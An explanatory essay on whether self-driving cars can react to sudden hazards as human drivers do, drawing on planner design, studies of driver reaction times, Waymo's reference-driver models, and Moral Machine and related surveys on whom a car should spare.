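# Can self-driving cars respond to unexpected events as people do, taking account of who is in the car and who may be struck?

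## The question, and how a self-driving car chooses what to do

A self-driving car uses software to steer, brake and accelerate in place of a human driver. Some of these cars already carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, says its cars have driven themselves more than 200 million miles (*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2026). Engineers, lawyers and philosophers disagree about how such a car should behave when something sudden happens and people may get hurt. Human drivers may react differently when a child is on board, or when the person in the road is old or on a bicycle, and part of the disagreement is about whether software can or should do the same.

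Suppose a car is moving at 25 mph along a street lined with parked vehicles when a child runs out from behind a van. The car cannot swerve without endangering a cyclist in the next lane, and another child is sitting in the back seat. A similar collision happened on 23 January 2026 near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. A child came out from behind a tall SUV into the path of a Waymo taxi, which braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it struck the child, according to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026). The child had minor injuries, and other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026). The cyclist and the child passenger are invented to make the case harder.

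The case raises three separate questions. The first is whether the car can detect the relevant facts, such as that the figure in the road is a child, that the person alongside is on a bicycle, and that a passenger is also a child. The second is whether its driving policy, the part of the system that turns sensor data into steering, braking and acceleration, can respond to those facts as a person would. The third is whether it should. A yes to one does not settle the others. A car might tell children from adults quite reliably and still brake identically for both. A policy trained on human driving might leave more room around children even though no part of it is labelled "child". And if a car were as protective of a child in the back seat as a parent would be, perhaps no regulator should allow it on a public road.

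### From sensors to brakes

In the classical, modular design, separate pieces of software work in sequence, each on the output of the one before. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the sequence. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) first collect raw data, which perception software turns into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction software then forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds. The planner compares possible paths for the car and chooses one, and the control software converts that path into commands to the steering, throttle and brakes.

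In the opening case, the perception software would report a small moving figure beside the van and a cyclist to the left. The prediction software would project the child's path across the lane and the cyclist's path straight ahead. The planner would compare braking in lane with braking and moving over. A later stage cannot use information that an earlier one leaves out, so if the perception software labels every person on foot "pedestrian", the planner cannot treat a child differently. None of the sensors that Nebot and Berrio Perez list detects who is in the back seat.

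Planners usually give each possible path a score, called its cost, and choose the path with the lowest. *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) gives the formula that the Chinese developer Baidu used in its test cars at the time. It adds three penalties, which grow with sharp bends, distance from the centre of the lane, and closeness to obstacles. The obstacle penalty depends on the gap between a box around the car and a box around the obstacle. It is zero beyond an outer distance and rises as the gap shrinks. Inside a safety buffer, it becomes so large that the planner in effect discards the path. Once the planner has found the path with the lowest total, it sets the car's speed along it. Traffic law is a hard constraint, so a low cost cannot make an illegal path acceptable.

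That formula has no term for who or what is inside the box. At the same gap, a child and a rubbish bin add the same cost unless an engineer sets the distances differently for each. The planner in *QuAD* (2024), a research paper on motion planning, has a longer list of hand-tuned costs: collision, following too closely, discomfort, drifting from the centreline, slow progress, speeding, leaving the lane, and getting into a position where even full braking could not prevent a crash. It too has a single collision cost for all other road users. Two published planners are weak evidence of what companies run today, but they show that a planner can work without information about a person's age or fragility.

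It is easy enough to add a penalty for risk to the way a car chooses what to do. In *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle*, a patent assigned to Google, Teller and Lombrozo (2014) considered a car stuck behind a large truck that hides a traffic light. The car might change lanes to see better. For each thing that could go wrong, the inventors assigned a magnitude and multiplied it by the probability to get a penalty.

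| Bad event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| Being hit by an oncoming vehicle | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| Being hit from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| Being hit by the large truck | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| Interfering with a planned right turn | 50 | 100% | 50 |

Two small penalties for lost sensor information bring the total to 8 if the car has no turn planned and 58 if it has. In one version of the example the better view is worth 30, so changing lanes scores 22 without a planned turn and minus 28 with one. Hitting a pedestrian has by far the largest magnitude, but it barely affects either result because the chance of it is so small. These figures come from a worked example, and the patent is not evidence that any car ever used them. They do show that a judgement about people would enter such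 a system as a number that somebody typed in. Teller and Lombrozo gave all pedestrians the same number, though they suggested a higher one for hitting an ambulance or police car than for hitting other vehicles.

### One network in place of the sequence

An end-to-end system is a single neural network that developers train to turn sensor input into driving output, without hand-written rules in between. Tesla moved to this design in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, one network in that version replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code.

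Training begins with imitation learning. Developers give the network camera footage recorded while people drove, and it predicts how each driver used the wheel and pedals. The developers then adjust it until its predictions match what the drivers did. In the opening case, such a network would brake because people braked in similar recordings; it has no explicit rule that hitting a child is bad. The method is weakest for unexpected events, meaning road situations that are rare or absent in the training data. Nebot and Berrio Perez add that human responses in recordings of such events may be inconsistent. Developers therefore follow imitation with reinforcement learning, in which the network is trained on rare and dangerous scenes, many of them simulated, and receives numerical rewards for wider safety margins, smoother driving and less need for a human to take over.

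The designs differ in what an engineer can find out afterwards. If a modular car fails to brake for a child, engineers can use its logs to learn whether the software missed the child or detected the child and planned badly. Miller observes in *Seeing Like a Sedan* that when Tesla's network brakes, nobody can be certain whether it responded to a red light, a pedestrian or some unrelated pattern such as a missing manhole cover. This difference matters a good deal for assessing moral weight, which is how much a possible harm to one person counts against a possible harm to another. An inspector can read the weights in a modular car's cost table, but has to infer a single network's weights by showing it many scenes and recording what it does.

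Commercial systems do not divide neatly into the two types. Waymo also trains its driving model end to end, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. But the model also produces explicit objects and road layouts, and a separate layer checks each path it proposes against physical limits and traffic law, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Waymo calls this layer non-negotiable. Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's head of onboard software, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models still hallucinate and that a car on the road has no refresh button. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument because it is selling its design against Tesla's, although Miller makes much the same point about opacity. Such a check could also block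 some responses a human driver would make. If the model had learned to swerve over a solid line to avoid a child, whether the car did so would depend on how the engineers had written the exception to the traffic rule.

### The trolley problem

In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot described the driver of a runaway tram heading toward five men working on the track. He can only stay on that track or steer onto another, where one man is working, and he will kill anyone on the track he takes. Many people think he may steer toward the one man, but also think it would be wrong, in a later version of the case, to push a man off a bridge so that his body stops the tram and saves the five. The trolley problem is the difficulty of finding a principle that accounts for both judgements.

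The tram dilemma extends easily to self-driving cars. A human driver has to improvise in an unavoidable collision, where every available path carries a high chance of hitting someone or something, but a manufacturer writes or trains the software months ahead and can consider in advance what the car should do. In a 2016 interview quoted in *Social Impact*, a section of an artificial intelligence textbook, Barack Obama described a car that could swerve to avoid a pedestrian but hit a wall and kill its own occupant. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put similar dilemmas to the public through an online platform, the Moral Machine.

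Manufacturers have generally answered that they are building safe cars, not programming trolley problems. Chris Gerdes, a Stanford engineer who worked on the question with Ford, thinks that answer is fair but incomplete. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), he points out that the car will behave in some way when a collision is unavoidable, whether someone designed that behaviour or it emerged from other rules.

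### How values get into the car

Engineers can express values as costs, like those above, or as rules. Gerdes proposes rules based on traffic law and court decisions. Under these rules, the car owes a duty of care to every road user. It may break the traffic code if necessary to avoid a collision, for instance by crossing a double yellow line to miss a bicycle when nothing is coming the other way. If someone else creates the danger, the car must do everything physically possible to avoid hitting that person, short of endangering a third party. In the opening case, the car would brake as hard as it can and stay out of the cyclist's lane. Gerdes does not estimate whose life is worth more, and he argues that no system could predict the injuries well enough to do so. His rule is simple and needs no data about anyone's age. It appeals partly because it places the risk on the person who broke the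 rules, but that is easier to accept when the person is a driver who ran a red light than when it is a small child.

A self-driving car can also pick up values from recordings of human driving. If drivers leave more room around children, a policy that copies them may do so too, and Tesla has claimed that its cars learn human values from data like this. Imitation can also copy bad habits, and Nebot and Berrio Perez warn of "human-style biases". How much of the copied behaviour survives later training depends partly on the rewards engineers choose. By the same account, Rivian, an American carmaker, uses reinforcement learning to encourage safe and smooth driving, not human values in general. Waymo says that it once relied heavily on recordings of human drivers, but that its cars have now driven far more miles without a driver than those recordings cover. Hand-written and copied values can also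 be combined, as in *QuAD*, where the learned planners imitate a planner with hand-tuned costs.

The remaining route is to ask people what a car ought to do and build a model of their answers. For example, developers can train a reward model on human comparisons ("this action was better than that one") so that it can score actions nobody has judged. Those scores can then guide the training of a driving policy. The Moral Machine researchers, quoted in the textbook, hoped that a community could decide what is right and have machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences". This would require the community to agree and the car to recognise the features those preferences depend on.

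### Two ways of treating people differently

Suppose a planner scores the harm on a path as the product of the probability of hitting a person, the severity of the injury the impact would cause, and that person's moral weight. It could treat an elderly pedestrian differently by changing the moral weight or the other two factors.

Value weighting changes the moral weight given to a person's life or injury because of who the person is. A planner that counted an 80-year-old pedestrian's death as half as bad as a 30-year-old's would, other things being equal, accept a greater risk of hitting the 80-year-old. Vulnerability weighting means taking more care around a person because the same impact would injure them more or because they move less predictably. A planner that used it would keep the car farther from the same 80-year-old.

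Adjusting for a person's vulnerability and adjusting their moral weight can be hard to tell apart from outside. In an invented example, an impact would injure the older of two pedestrians twice as badly, but the planner gives that pedestrian half the moral weight. The two effects cancel, so the car passes both pedestrians at the same distance. An observer would see equal treatment, although the software was discounting one of them for age. Vulnerability weighting can also have awkward results. It slows the car slightly in ordinary traffic, but in an unavoidable collision, extra care for a fragile person can mean more risk for a sturdier one.

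In the opening case, the car uses vulnerability weighting if it slows down beside the parked van because a child might be behind it, and value weighting if it ranks that child's life above the cyclist's. A belt and the car's body protect the child in the back seat, while the cyclist and the child in the road have neither, so vulnerability weighting would probably lead the car to give most weight to protecting the people outside. A parent at the wheel might put the child in the back seat first. Philosophers call this partiality, giving more weight to people with whom one has a special relationship, and a taxi has no such relationship with its passengers.

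### What "as a person would" means

The phrase "as people do" covers both stated judgements and enacted responses. A stated judgement is what a person says a driver or car should do, given time to consider. An enacted response is what a driver does on the road or in a simulator. Someone may say she would never swerve toward a cyclist, and then do it when a child runs into the road. At 25 mph a car covers about eleven metres each second, so if the child appears that far ahead, she has about one second to notice, decide and steer or brake. Her response may express her values, or mostly her reflexes.

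People may not drive the way they say in surveys that a driver should. A car that learned from recorded driving and a car that learned from surveys could therefore both respond "as people do" and still act differently when a child runs into the road.

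## What human drivers do in an emergency

Researchers have measured quite closely when drivers brake or steer in an emergency, and which way they steer. They know far less about whether drivers react differently depending on who is in the road or in the back seat.

### From noticing to braking

When the car ahead brakes without warning, the driver behind has to infer its change in speed from the growth of its image, an effect psychologists call looming. From far away, the image grows too slowly for the eye to detect. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes a computer model of a driver with this limitation and compares its behaviour with that of real people. In one simulated run, two cars were travelling at about 34 mph, 1.5 seconds apart. The simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to detect that the car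 ahead was slowing, another 0.6 seconds to give up its plan to carry on, and 0.2 seconds to move a foot from the accelerator to the brake. Its car began to slow 1.4 seconds after the one ahead, having covered about 21 metres in that time.

The 0.6 seconds between detecting the danger and changing the plan reflect surprise, which *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) defines as the violation of an expectation about something outside the driver, such as another road user's behaviour. A common measure is the negative logarithm of the probability the driver gave to what happened. An event she gave a 50% chance scores about 0.7, and one she gave a 1% chance scores about 4.6. Brake lights are expected in a queue approaching a red light, where they may call for no response, but are surprising on an empty motorway. On this account, the driver changes what she is doing only when her surprise has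 built up to a threshold. She responds sooner when the danger develops quickly because her surprise builds up faster.

Drivers' reaction times vary with the situation. In four simulator experiments in which a vehicle ahead braked unexpectedly, the average ranged from 1.04 to 3.16 seconds, and it was shortest when the gap was small and the braking hard. An influential proposal from 2000 had put the response to an unexpected event at 1.25 seconds. Drivers facing an oncoming car may also deliberately wait before responding. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) describes a pattern of stimulus, wait and response, in which the wait depends on how much time is left and how uncertain the other car's path is.

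The person in the road could affect when a driver reacts, through what the driver expects that person to do. A driver who thinks children are likely to run out near a school should be less surprised when one does, and might already have slowed down. An adult standing at the same kerb might give her no reason to slow down. This would be vulnerability weighting rather than value weighting. It is only an inference from the theory, though, because Schumann and colleagues tested their model with other vehicles, not pedestrians.

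### Braking, steering or doing nothing

Estimates of how often drivers take evasive action before a crash vary widely. In *Looking for an out*, Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025) cite one crash study that found evasive action in 32% of cases and another that found it in 100%. They think data quality probably explains most of the gap. Naturalistic driving data, recorded by instrumented cars that volunteers use in daily life, give a better view. One analysis of rear-end crashes and near-crashes in such data found an evasive manoeuvre in the great majority of events. However, in a Canadian simulator study in which another car turned into the driver's lane without stopping, about a tenth of participants crashed with no noticeable reaction. Schumann and colleagues suggest these participants may have been distracted.

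Time and space largely determine whether a driver brakes or steers. In a 1991 experiment that Johnson and colleagues review, a car pulled out from the right and stopped across the participant's path when the participant was 2.0, 2.4 or 2.8 seconds from the collision point. Participants with more time tended to brake without steering, while those with less tended to swerve left, in front of the other car, often without braking. About 80% crashed. Drivers in real rear-end conflicts, however, seem to prefer braking when time is short. Individuals also differ a good deal in how they respond to the same situation.

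In one simulator experiment in the review, a pedestrian stepped into the lane from the right. Participants either braked, or braked and swerved left, the direction the pedestrian was moving. Some researchers have called it irrational to swerve in the same direction as the obstacle. Johnson and colleagues object that this judgment relies on hindsight, because the driver cannot know in advance whether the obstacle will keep moving or stop halfway across. If it stops, swerving the other way causes the collision.

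Their own experiment, in a simulator at the University of Leeds, shows how much this uncertainty matters. An oncoming car unexpectedly steered toward each participant's lane at one of three angles. When the angle was steep, most people escaped toward the opposite lane, and when it was shallow, they typically steered toward the shoulder. At the medium angle, where neither side was clearly safe, most of them crashed. Schumann and colleagues ran their model through the same scenes, and it crashed in 82% of the medium cases. When the model could compare ten times as many possible manoeuvres, the figure fell to 52%. Part of the human failure may therefore come from how few options a person can consider in the time, and a car that copied the human response exactly would crash in the same situations.

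Faster reactions do not always help, however. When the researchers removed the build-up of surprise, so that the model reacted as soon as it detected a change, it avoided every collision in the version of the Canadian scene where the other car did not stop. But in the shallow-angle scene it mostly crashed, because it braked to a halt before it was clear which side would be free and then could not steer out of the way.

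### The attentive driver that Waymo uses for comparison

Waymo judges its cars against a reference driver model, a mathematical model of how an attentive human would have reacted. The company calls its established version NIEON, for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2022), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues describe it as a driver who is always attentive and performs consistently, and who does not exist in the human population.

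The model takes its response time from a method that Johan Engström and others at Waymo developed. An analyst watches the scene and marks two moments. One is the first surprising evidence of danger, such as an unexpected brake light. The other is the point at which the danger has become clear, which for a car ahead is when its image is expanding at 0.05 radians per second. The interval between them is the ramp-up time. For rear-end conflicts, Waymo's researchers found this relationship, in seconds:

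response time = 0.63 + 0.47 × ramp-up time

If the danger is clear at once, the model driver responds after 0.63 seconds. If it takes one second to become clear, she responds 1.1 seconds after the first evidence. The researchers fitted the equation to 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes from a large American study of naturalistic driving. They began with 60 and removed 14 because the driver had looked away, five because the driver did not respond, one because the driver was drowsy, and four for technical reasons. The equation therefore describes alert drivers who were watching the road and responded.

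NIEON then brakes or swerves within limits that the researchers took largely from human near-crashes. Its deceleration increases at 30 metres per second cubed and reaches a maximum of 8.3 metres per second squared in a little under 0.3 seconds. The researchers also simulate braking while swerving left and while swerving right, and they discard any swerve that would leave the road or hit a fixed object. They then estimate the risk of serious injury from whether the simulated car collides and how fast it is going.

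These figures give a rough estimate for the child who runs out from behind a van. At 25 mph, the model driver travels about 7 metres before the brakes take effect and another 9 before the car stops. If the child appears 11 metres ahead and the driver only brakes, the car hits the child at about 20 mph. This estimate uses the rear-end equation, although Waymo fits separate equations to other kinds of conflict. The result would be the same for an adult or a cyclist at that distance, because the calculation does not take account of who is at risk.

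Scanlon and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, tested the NIEON model on reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. In 16 of the simulated cases, Waymo's software had to take urgent action because of something another road user did. The software avoided 12 of these collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, while NIEON avoided 10 and reduced the risk by 84%. A difference of two collisions is small, although the software also reduced injury risk more than NIEON did in every case.

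The comparison leaves out how a person would have driven before the danger arose and who is in each vehicle. NIEON starts with the speed and position Waymo's software had already chosen, so it cannot represent a driver who would have slowed down earlier because she saw a school, or one who would have been speeding. The injury estimate assumes one person per vehicle, in whichever front seat carries the higher risk, so a child in the back makes no difference to the result.

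Waymo also uses NIEON as a pass mark when it tests its software in staged and simulated conflicts, and it applied a model of this kind to the Santa Monica collision. The company can make the standard stricter or looser by changing the model's response time, according to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022). In these tests, "as well as an attentive human" therefore has a precise meaning, which depends on the response time Waymo chooses.

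In June 2026 Waymo announced a successor to NIEON, ReD (Reference Driver), which it developed with Delft University of Technology. NIEON mainly models when a person would react. According to Waymo (2026), ReD also models which manoeuvre the person would choose, and it works without an analyst marking the scene by hand. ReD belongs to the same line of research as the model by Schumann and colleagues, which predicts several paths the other vehicle might take, assuming that vehicle will probably follow the rules until it visibly breaks them. Once enough surprise has built up, their model compares new plans and picks the one with the best score.

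Six things go into the score:

- keeping the desired speed
- staying in the lane and on the road
- avoiding harsh braking and steering
- preventing a collision, or reducing the impact speed
- keeping a safety margin
- gaining information about what will happen next

The model does not consider who would be hit. It uses impact speed as its measure of severity, so two collisions at the same relative speed count equally whoever is involved. It still matched human choices between braking and steering fairly well, even in the Canadian scene, where it was not adjusted to fit the data. This suggests that we can explain how people respond to a swerving or braking car without assuming they make a moral calculation, but it leaves open how they respond to a child. Schumann and colleagues write that the model would need further work even to represent how drivers perceive a pedestrian stepping in from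 the side.

### Choosing a victim in virtual reality

Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) at Osnabrück University in Germany studied the choice of victim directly in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*. Participants wore a headset and drove a virtual car on a suburban road. Two obstacles, drawn at random from a set of objects, animals and people, appeared ahead, one in each lane, and the participant had to choose which to run over. Long sessions in a headset can cause nausea, so each person made only nine choices per condition, and the researchers pooled everyone's answers.

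They then tested whether a single scale could explain the choices. Their "value of life" model gives every obstacle one number. In the usual form of such a model, the probability that a driver spares A and hits B depends only on the difference between their two values:

P(spare A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(value of A − value of B))

Suppose a child has an invented value of 3, an adult 2 and a dog 0. Drivers would then spare the child over the adult about 73% of the time, the adult over the dog 88% of the time, and the child over the dog 95% of the time. The model is quite restrictive, because with ten kinds of obstacle it has only ten values to set, whereas a model with a separate number for each pairing has 45. Sütfeld and colleagues fitted both models, and a third that gave every obstacle in a category the same value. They concluded that simple one-dimensional scales describe these decisions well.

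The age and number of potential victims both seem to influence such choices. In *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* (Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues, 2018), also from Osnabrück, participants took victims' ages into account and were willing to swerve onto a pavement if this saved more lives. They were also surprisingly willing to sacrifice themselves. In an earlier experiment described by Sütfeld and colleagues, people sat in the cockpit of a virtual trolley and had 2.5 seconds to choose a track. They spared a group over a single person 96% of the time. When one man and one woman stood on the tracks, they hit the man in about 58% of cases.

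Severe time pressure made the choices in the Osnabrück car less consistent. In a model like the one above, the values would be closer together and more of the choices would be near 50%. Sütfeld and colleagues regard the inconsistency as an argument for letting an algorithm decide. It is also a reason to doubt that people on the road act on the values they show under easier conditions.

The set-up differs from a real emergency in ways that probably matter more than the quality of the graphics. Participants could not stop in time, could be certain that steering away from one obstacle would spare it, and had to choose a victim. Drivers on the road are usually trying to hit nobody, and the road research experiments described earlier suggest that they look for a gap and often misjudge it. They may never compare the people on either side. By limiting participants to two lanes and forcing a choice,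 the set-up removed nearly everything that determined the outcome at Leeds.

Putting people in a virtual car may not capture how they would act in a real emergency. *How does the method change what we measure?* compared virtual reality with written descriptions of traffic dilemmas and found largely the same choices, with minor shifts. The researchers took this as support for both methods, but it could equally mean that participants in a headset were still giving a stated judgement. In a study of the footbridge version of the trolley problem, however, about 10% of people who read the dilemma chose to push the man, compared with up to 70% in virtual reality.

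### A child in the back seat

No study appears to have tested whether drivers brake or steer differently in a real emergency when their own child is in the car. The simulator experiments above varied the movements of other vehicles, and the Osnabrück experiments varied the obstacles. Anyone who claims that a parent would swerve to protect the child, or that a self-driving car fails to do what a parent would, is relying on intuition.

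A child passenger could plausibly affect driving in three ways. A parent might drive more cautiously from the start, leaving a longer gap or slowing beside parked cars. The child might distract her, and NIEON excludes drivers who are looking over their shoulder. Or she might steer to keep the impact away from the back seat. This last response is the least likely to fit in the time available, because noticing and reacting take up most of the second she has, though it is what people usually have in mind when they imagine the dilemma.

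The closest evidence comes from dilemmas in which people have time to think, and it doesn't show how they would act at the wheel. Sütfeld and colleagues cite research in which people were less willing to sacrifice one person to save a greater number when they felt emotionally closer to the potential victim. This is consistent with parents favouring their own children. Bergmann and colleagues found that people were willing to sacrifice themselves, but that willingness might also disappear if a child were in the car with them.

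It would be hard to tell from crash records whether parents respond differently to danger when their children are in the car. Parents may take different routes with children on board, and drive at different times of day and at different speeds, which could also explain a difference in their crashes. A simulator could present the same hazard to parents with and without a child passenger, but the parents would know that the child was in no real danger.

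### Whom drivers stop for

Drivers do treat people differently in ordinary situations, where they have longer to look. At a pedestrian crossing without traffic lights, the driver has to decide whether to stop for someone waiting. NITC, a transport research programme at Portland State University, cites a study in which researchers gave pedestrians canes to suggest a disability. Drivers yielded sooner to them. This looks like the extra care for vulnerable people that many would want a car to copy, though a cane is only a rough stand-in for old age, and the result doesn't show how drivers treat children.

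The same discretion can work against some pedestrians. In *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2015) had three Black and three White men use a marked crosswalk in Portland, Oregon, while observers counted the cars that passed. Across 88 crossings and 173 drivers, twice as many cars passed the Black men as the White men before one stopped, and the Black men waited 32% longer. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Racial Bias Extends to the Crosswalk*, the researchers did not question the drivers and cautioned that they could not identify the source of the bias.

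Coughenour, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Examining racial bias as a potential factor in pedestrian crashes*, found a more dangerous version of the same behaviour. At a crossing in a high-income area, more cars drove through while a Black woman was already in the road than while a White pedestrian was. Denning, in *The Role of Race—and Brain Science—in Pedestrian Fatalities*, points out that there was no significant racial difference at a crossing in a low-income area. The experiment seems to have used one pedestrian of each race, so other differences between them could explain part of the result. The evidence for the Portland finding is stronger, since NITC reports that researchers have replicated it elsewhere.

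None of these drivers faced an emergency, and the bias may shrink when there is no time to look at who is crossing. But most recordings of human driving are of ordinary traffic, so they would show drivers stopping sooner for someone with a cane and later for a Black pedestrian. A policy trained to imitate those drivers could learn either habit.

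## What people say a car should do, and for whom

Designers could model a self-driving car on how people drive or on what people say the car should do. Researchers can use surveys to study cases too rare or too dangerous to observe on the road, including a car that must kill either its passenger or someone outside. Most people say that the car should save the larger number of people. They disagree much more about whether it should put a child before an old person, and their answers depend on how researchers ask the question.

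### The passenger or the people in the road

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys of people in the United States. In the first, 182 people considered a car that would kill ten pedestrians unless it sacrificed its one passenger. About 76% thought sacrificing the passenger was the more moral choice. The participants also rated how a car should be programmed, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), and the median answer was 85.

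Approval of sacrificing the passenger depended heavily on how many pedestrians it would save. In the second survey, 451 people considered cases in which it would save between 1 and 100. Only 23% approved when it would save one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved until it reached the level of the first survey. The passenger died only if the car swerved, so some respondents may have objected to the swerve itself rather than valued the passenger more than the pedestrian.

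In the third survey, 259 participants imagined riding alone, with a co-worker or with a family member. They rated the sacrifice as less moral when a relative was on board, but the average rating stayed above the midpoint of the scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 54 to 66. On a 100-point scale, their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them and their relative was only 19, compared with 50 for a car that would protect them both even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians.

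A fourth survey found the same gap without mentioning relatives. Participants divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to own, but only 33 as a car to buy for themselves. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all cars minimised deaths, but each buyer is tempted to choose one that protects its own passengers.

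The participants did not want a law to remove that choice. Even when the sacrifice would save ten people, average support for enforcing it was below the midpoint. In the sixth survey, 393 people imagined riding alone, with a relative or with their own child. Their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that regulation might cause more deaths than it prevented, because people would put off buying cars that are safer overall.

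That conclusion relies on what people said in 2015 about cars they could not buy, and Bonnefon and colleagues warn that opinion could change. A taxi passenger also differs from a buyer because she does not choose the software, though she can refuse to ride. People who imagined their own child in the car still thought it moral to save the greater number, but there were several lives on the other side, so the surveys don't show how people would weigh their own child against one child in the road.

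### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) tested preferences about many more kinds of people, analysing nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each visitor saw pictures of two possible outcomes of an unavoidable collision involving a self-driving car and clicked on the one they preferred. Each outcome killed a different group of up to five characters.

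The experiment varied nine attributes:

- humans or pets
- more lives or fewer
- young or elderly
- crossing legally or illegally
- higher or lower social status
- physically fit or less fit
- women or men
- pedestrians or passengers
- staying on course or swerving

Visitors judged 13 dilemmas per session. One was entirely random, and the other twelve were split evenly among six attributes: species, number, age, status, fitness and sex. A dilemma about age, for instance, set young characters against elderly ones. The software then randomized whether one group was inside the car, which group would survive if the car stayed on course, and whether any pedestrians were crossing legally.

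This randomisation lets researchers estimate the average effect of one attribute while the others vary. For age, the calculation is:

effect of age = share of young groups spared − share of elderly groups spared

The published effect of age was 0.49, which means visitors spared the young about three times out of four. The effect is the share of dilemmas in which they spared the young group minus the share in which they spared the elderly one. If they spared the young group in 745 of 1,000 dilemmas, for example, the effect would be 0.745 − 0.255 = 0.49. Some groups of both ages were crossing illegally and some were in the car, but these differences cancel out over enough random dilemmas.

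This average does not mean that visitors valued a young life three times as much as an old one. The same average would result if 49% of visitors always spared the young and the rest chose at random, or if everyone usually favoured the young but sometimes gave priority to something else. To give a planner a moral weight, an engineer would need a further model of how people trade one attribute against another. Researchers have since trained such models on these data.

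The preference for sparing the young was the third strongest, after the preferences for sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer. When single characters appeared, visitors were most likely to spare a baby in a pushchair, then a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman. The probability of sparing a girl was 0.15 higher than for an ordinary adult. Old men and old women ranked below every other human character except criminals.

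Visitors had only a weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers, and Awad and colleagues considered it too weak to be fully relevant to policy. The preference for sparing people who were crossing legally was moderate. If a child ran out against a signal, visitors would therefore be more inclined to spare the child because of their age, but less inclined because they were crossing illegally.

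Preferences varied more by country than by age, sex, education, income, politics or religion. Nearly 500,000 visitors gave these personal details, and none of them reversed the direction of a preference. The researchers grouped 130 countries by their pattern of answers and found three clusters. The Western cluster contained North America and much of Europe, the Eastern included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern combined Latin America with France and some territories with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern. All three clusters slightly preferred sparing pedestrians over passengers, to about the same degree. A company that used these answers to decide how much weight to give age would need to give it less in Japan than in Latin America.

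We can learn much less about the opening case from the experiment than its size suggests. None of its 20 kinds of character was a cyclist, and there was never any uncertainty about who was in front of the car or who would die. Nobody could be injured and survive, so the experiment could not test vulnerability weighting, and the preference for the young was value weighting. The characters were all strangers. Awad and colleagues left out relatives and spouses, partly because the earlier American surveys had found no strong effect of such relationships on moral judgements. The participants were volunteers who had found the website, and they may have been more interested in technology than their neighbours.

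### When people can choose equal treatment

The Moral Machine gave visitors no way to say that age should not matter. Bigman and Gray (2020) added such an option in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. Their first study had 2,352 participants after exclusions, from United States and British samples that roughly matched each country's population. Some participants had to choose, for example, whether a car should kill elderly people to save children or the reverse. Others could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

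When participants had to choose whom to save, their answers closely matched the Moral Machine results. For example, 87.7% chose to save women over men. But among participants who could also choose equal treatment, 97.9% wanted the car to treat men and women equally, and about 80% wanted it to treat children and elderly people equally. Equal treatment was also the most common answer for passengers and pedestrians, and for every other question except whether to save more people or fewer.

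In their reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad and colleagues objected to the wording because the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. They pointed out that an equally accurate third option would be for the car to "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much less appealing. Bigman and Gray had partly tested this in a second study of 843 Americans, where the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions, but 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore sex, and 84.7% wanted it to ignore status. A narrow majority now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

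Awad and colleagues also had unpublished answers from 585,531 Moral Machine visitors who set a slider for each attribute after finishing their dilemmas. The midpoint meant equal treatment. Visitors most often chose it for sex, fitness, passengers versus pedestrians, and social status, although their earlier choices had favoured people of higher status. For age, they mostly moved the slider toward saving the young. However, the software set each slider's starting position from the visitor's forced choices, which may have influenced the final position. The pattern was similar among visitors who moved the slider for a given attribute, but they also started from that position.

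A forced choice can make a tie-breaker look like a strong preference. If 100 people all think a car should ignore sex, each still has to choose someone to save. If 88 of them choose the woman out of habit or politeness, the result looks much like Bigman and Gray's. Awad and colleagues answer that people who wanted to ignore one attribute could have decided by another, since every dilemma varied at least two. If millions had done so, the effect of the ignored attribute would have disappeared. That is true, but most people clicking through pictures are not that careful.

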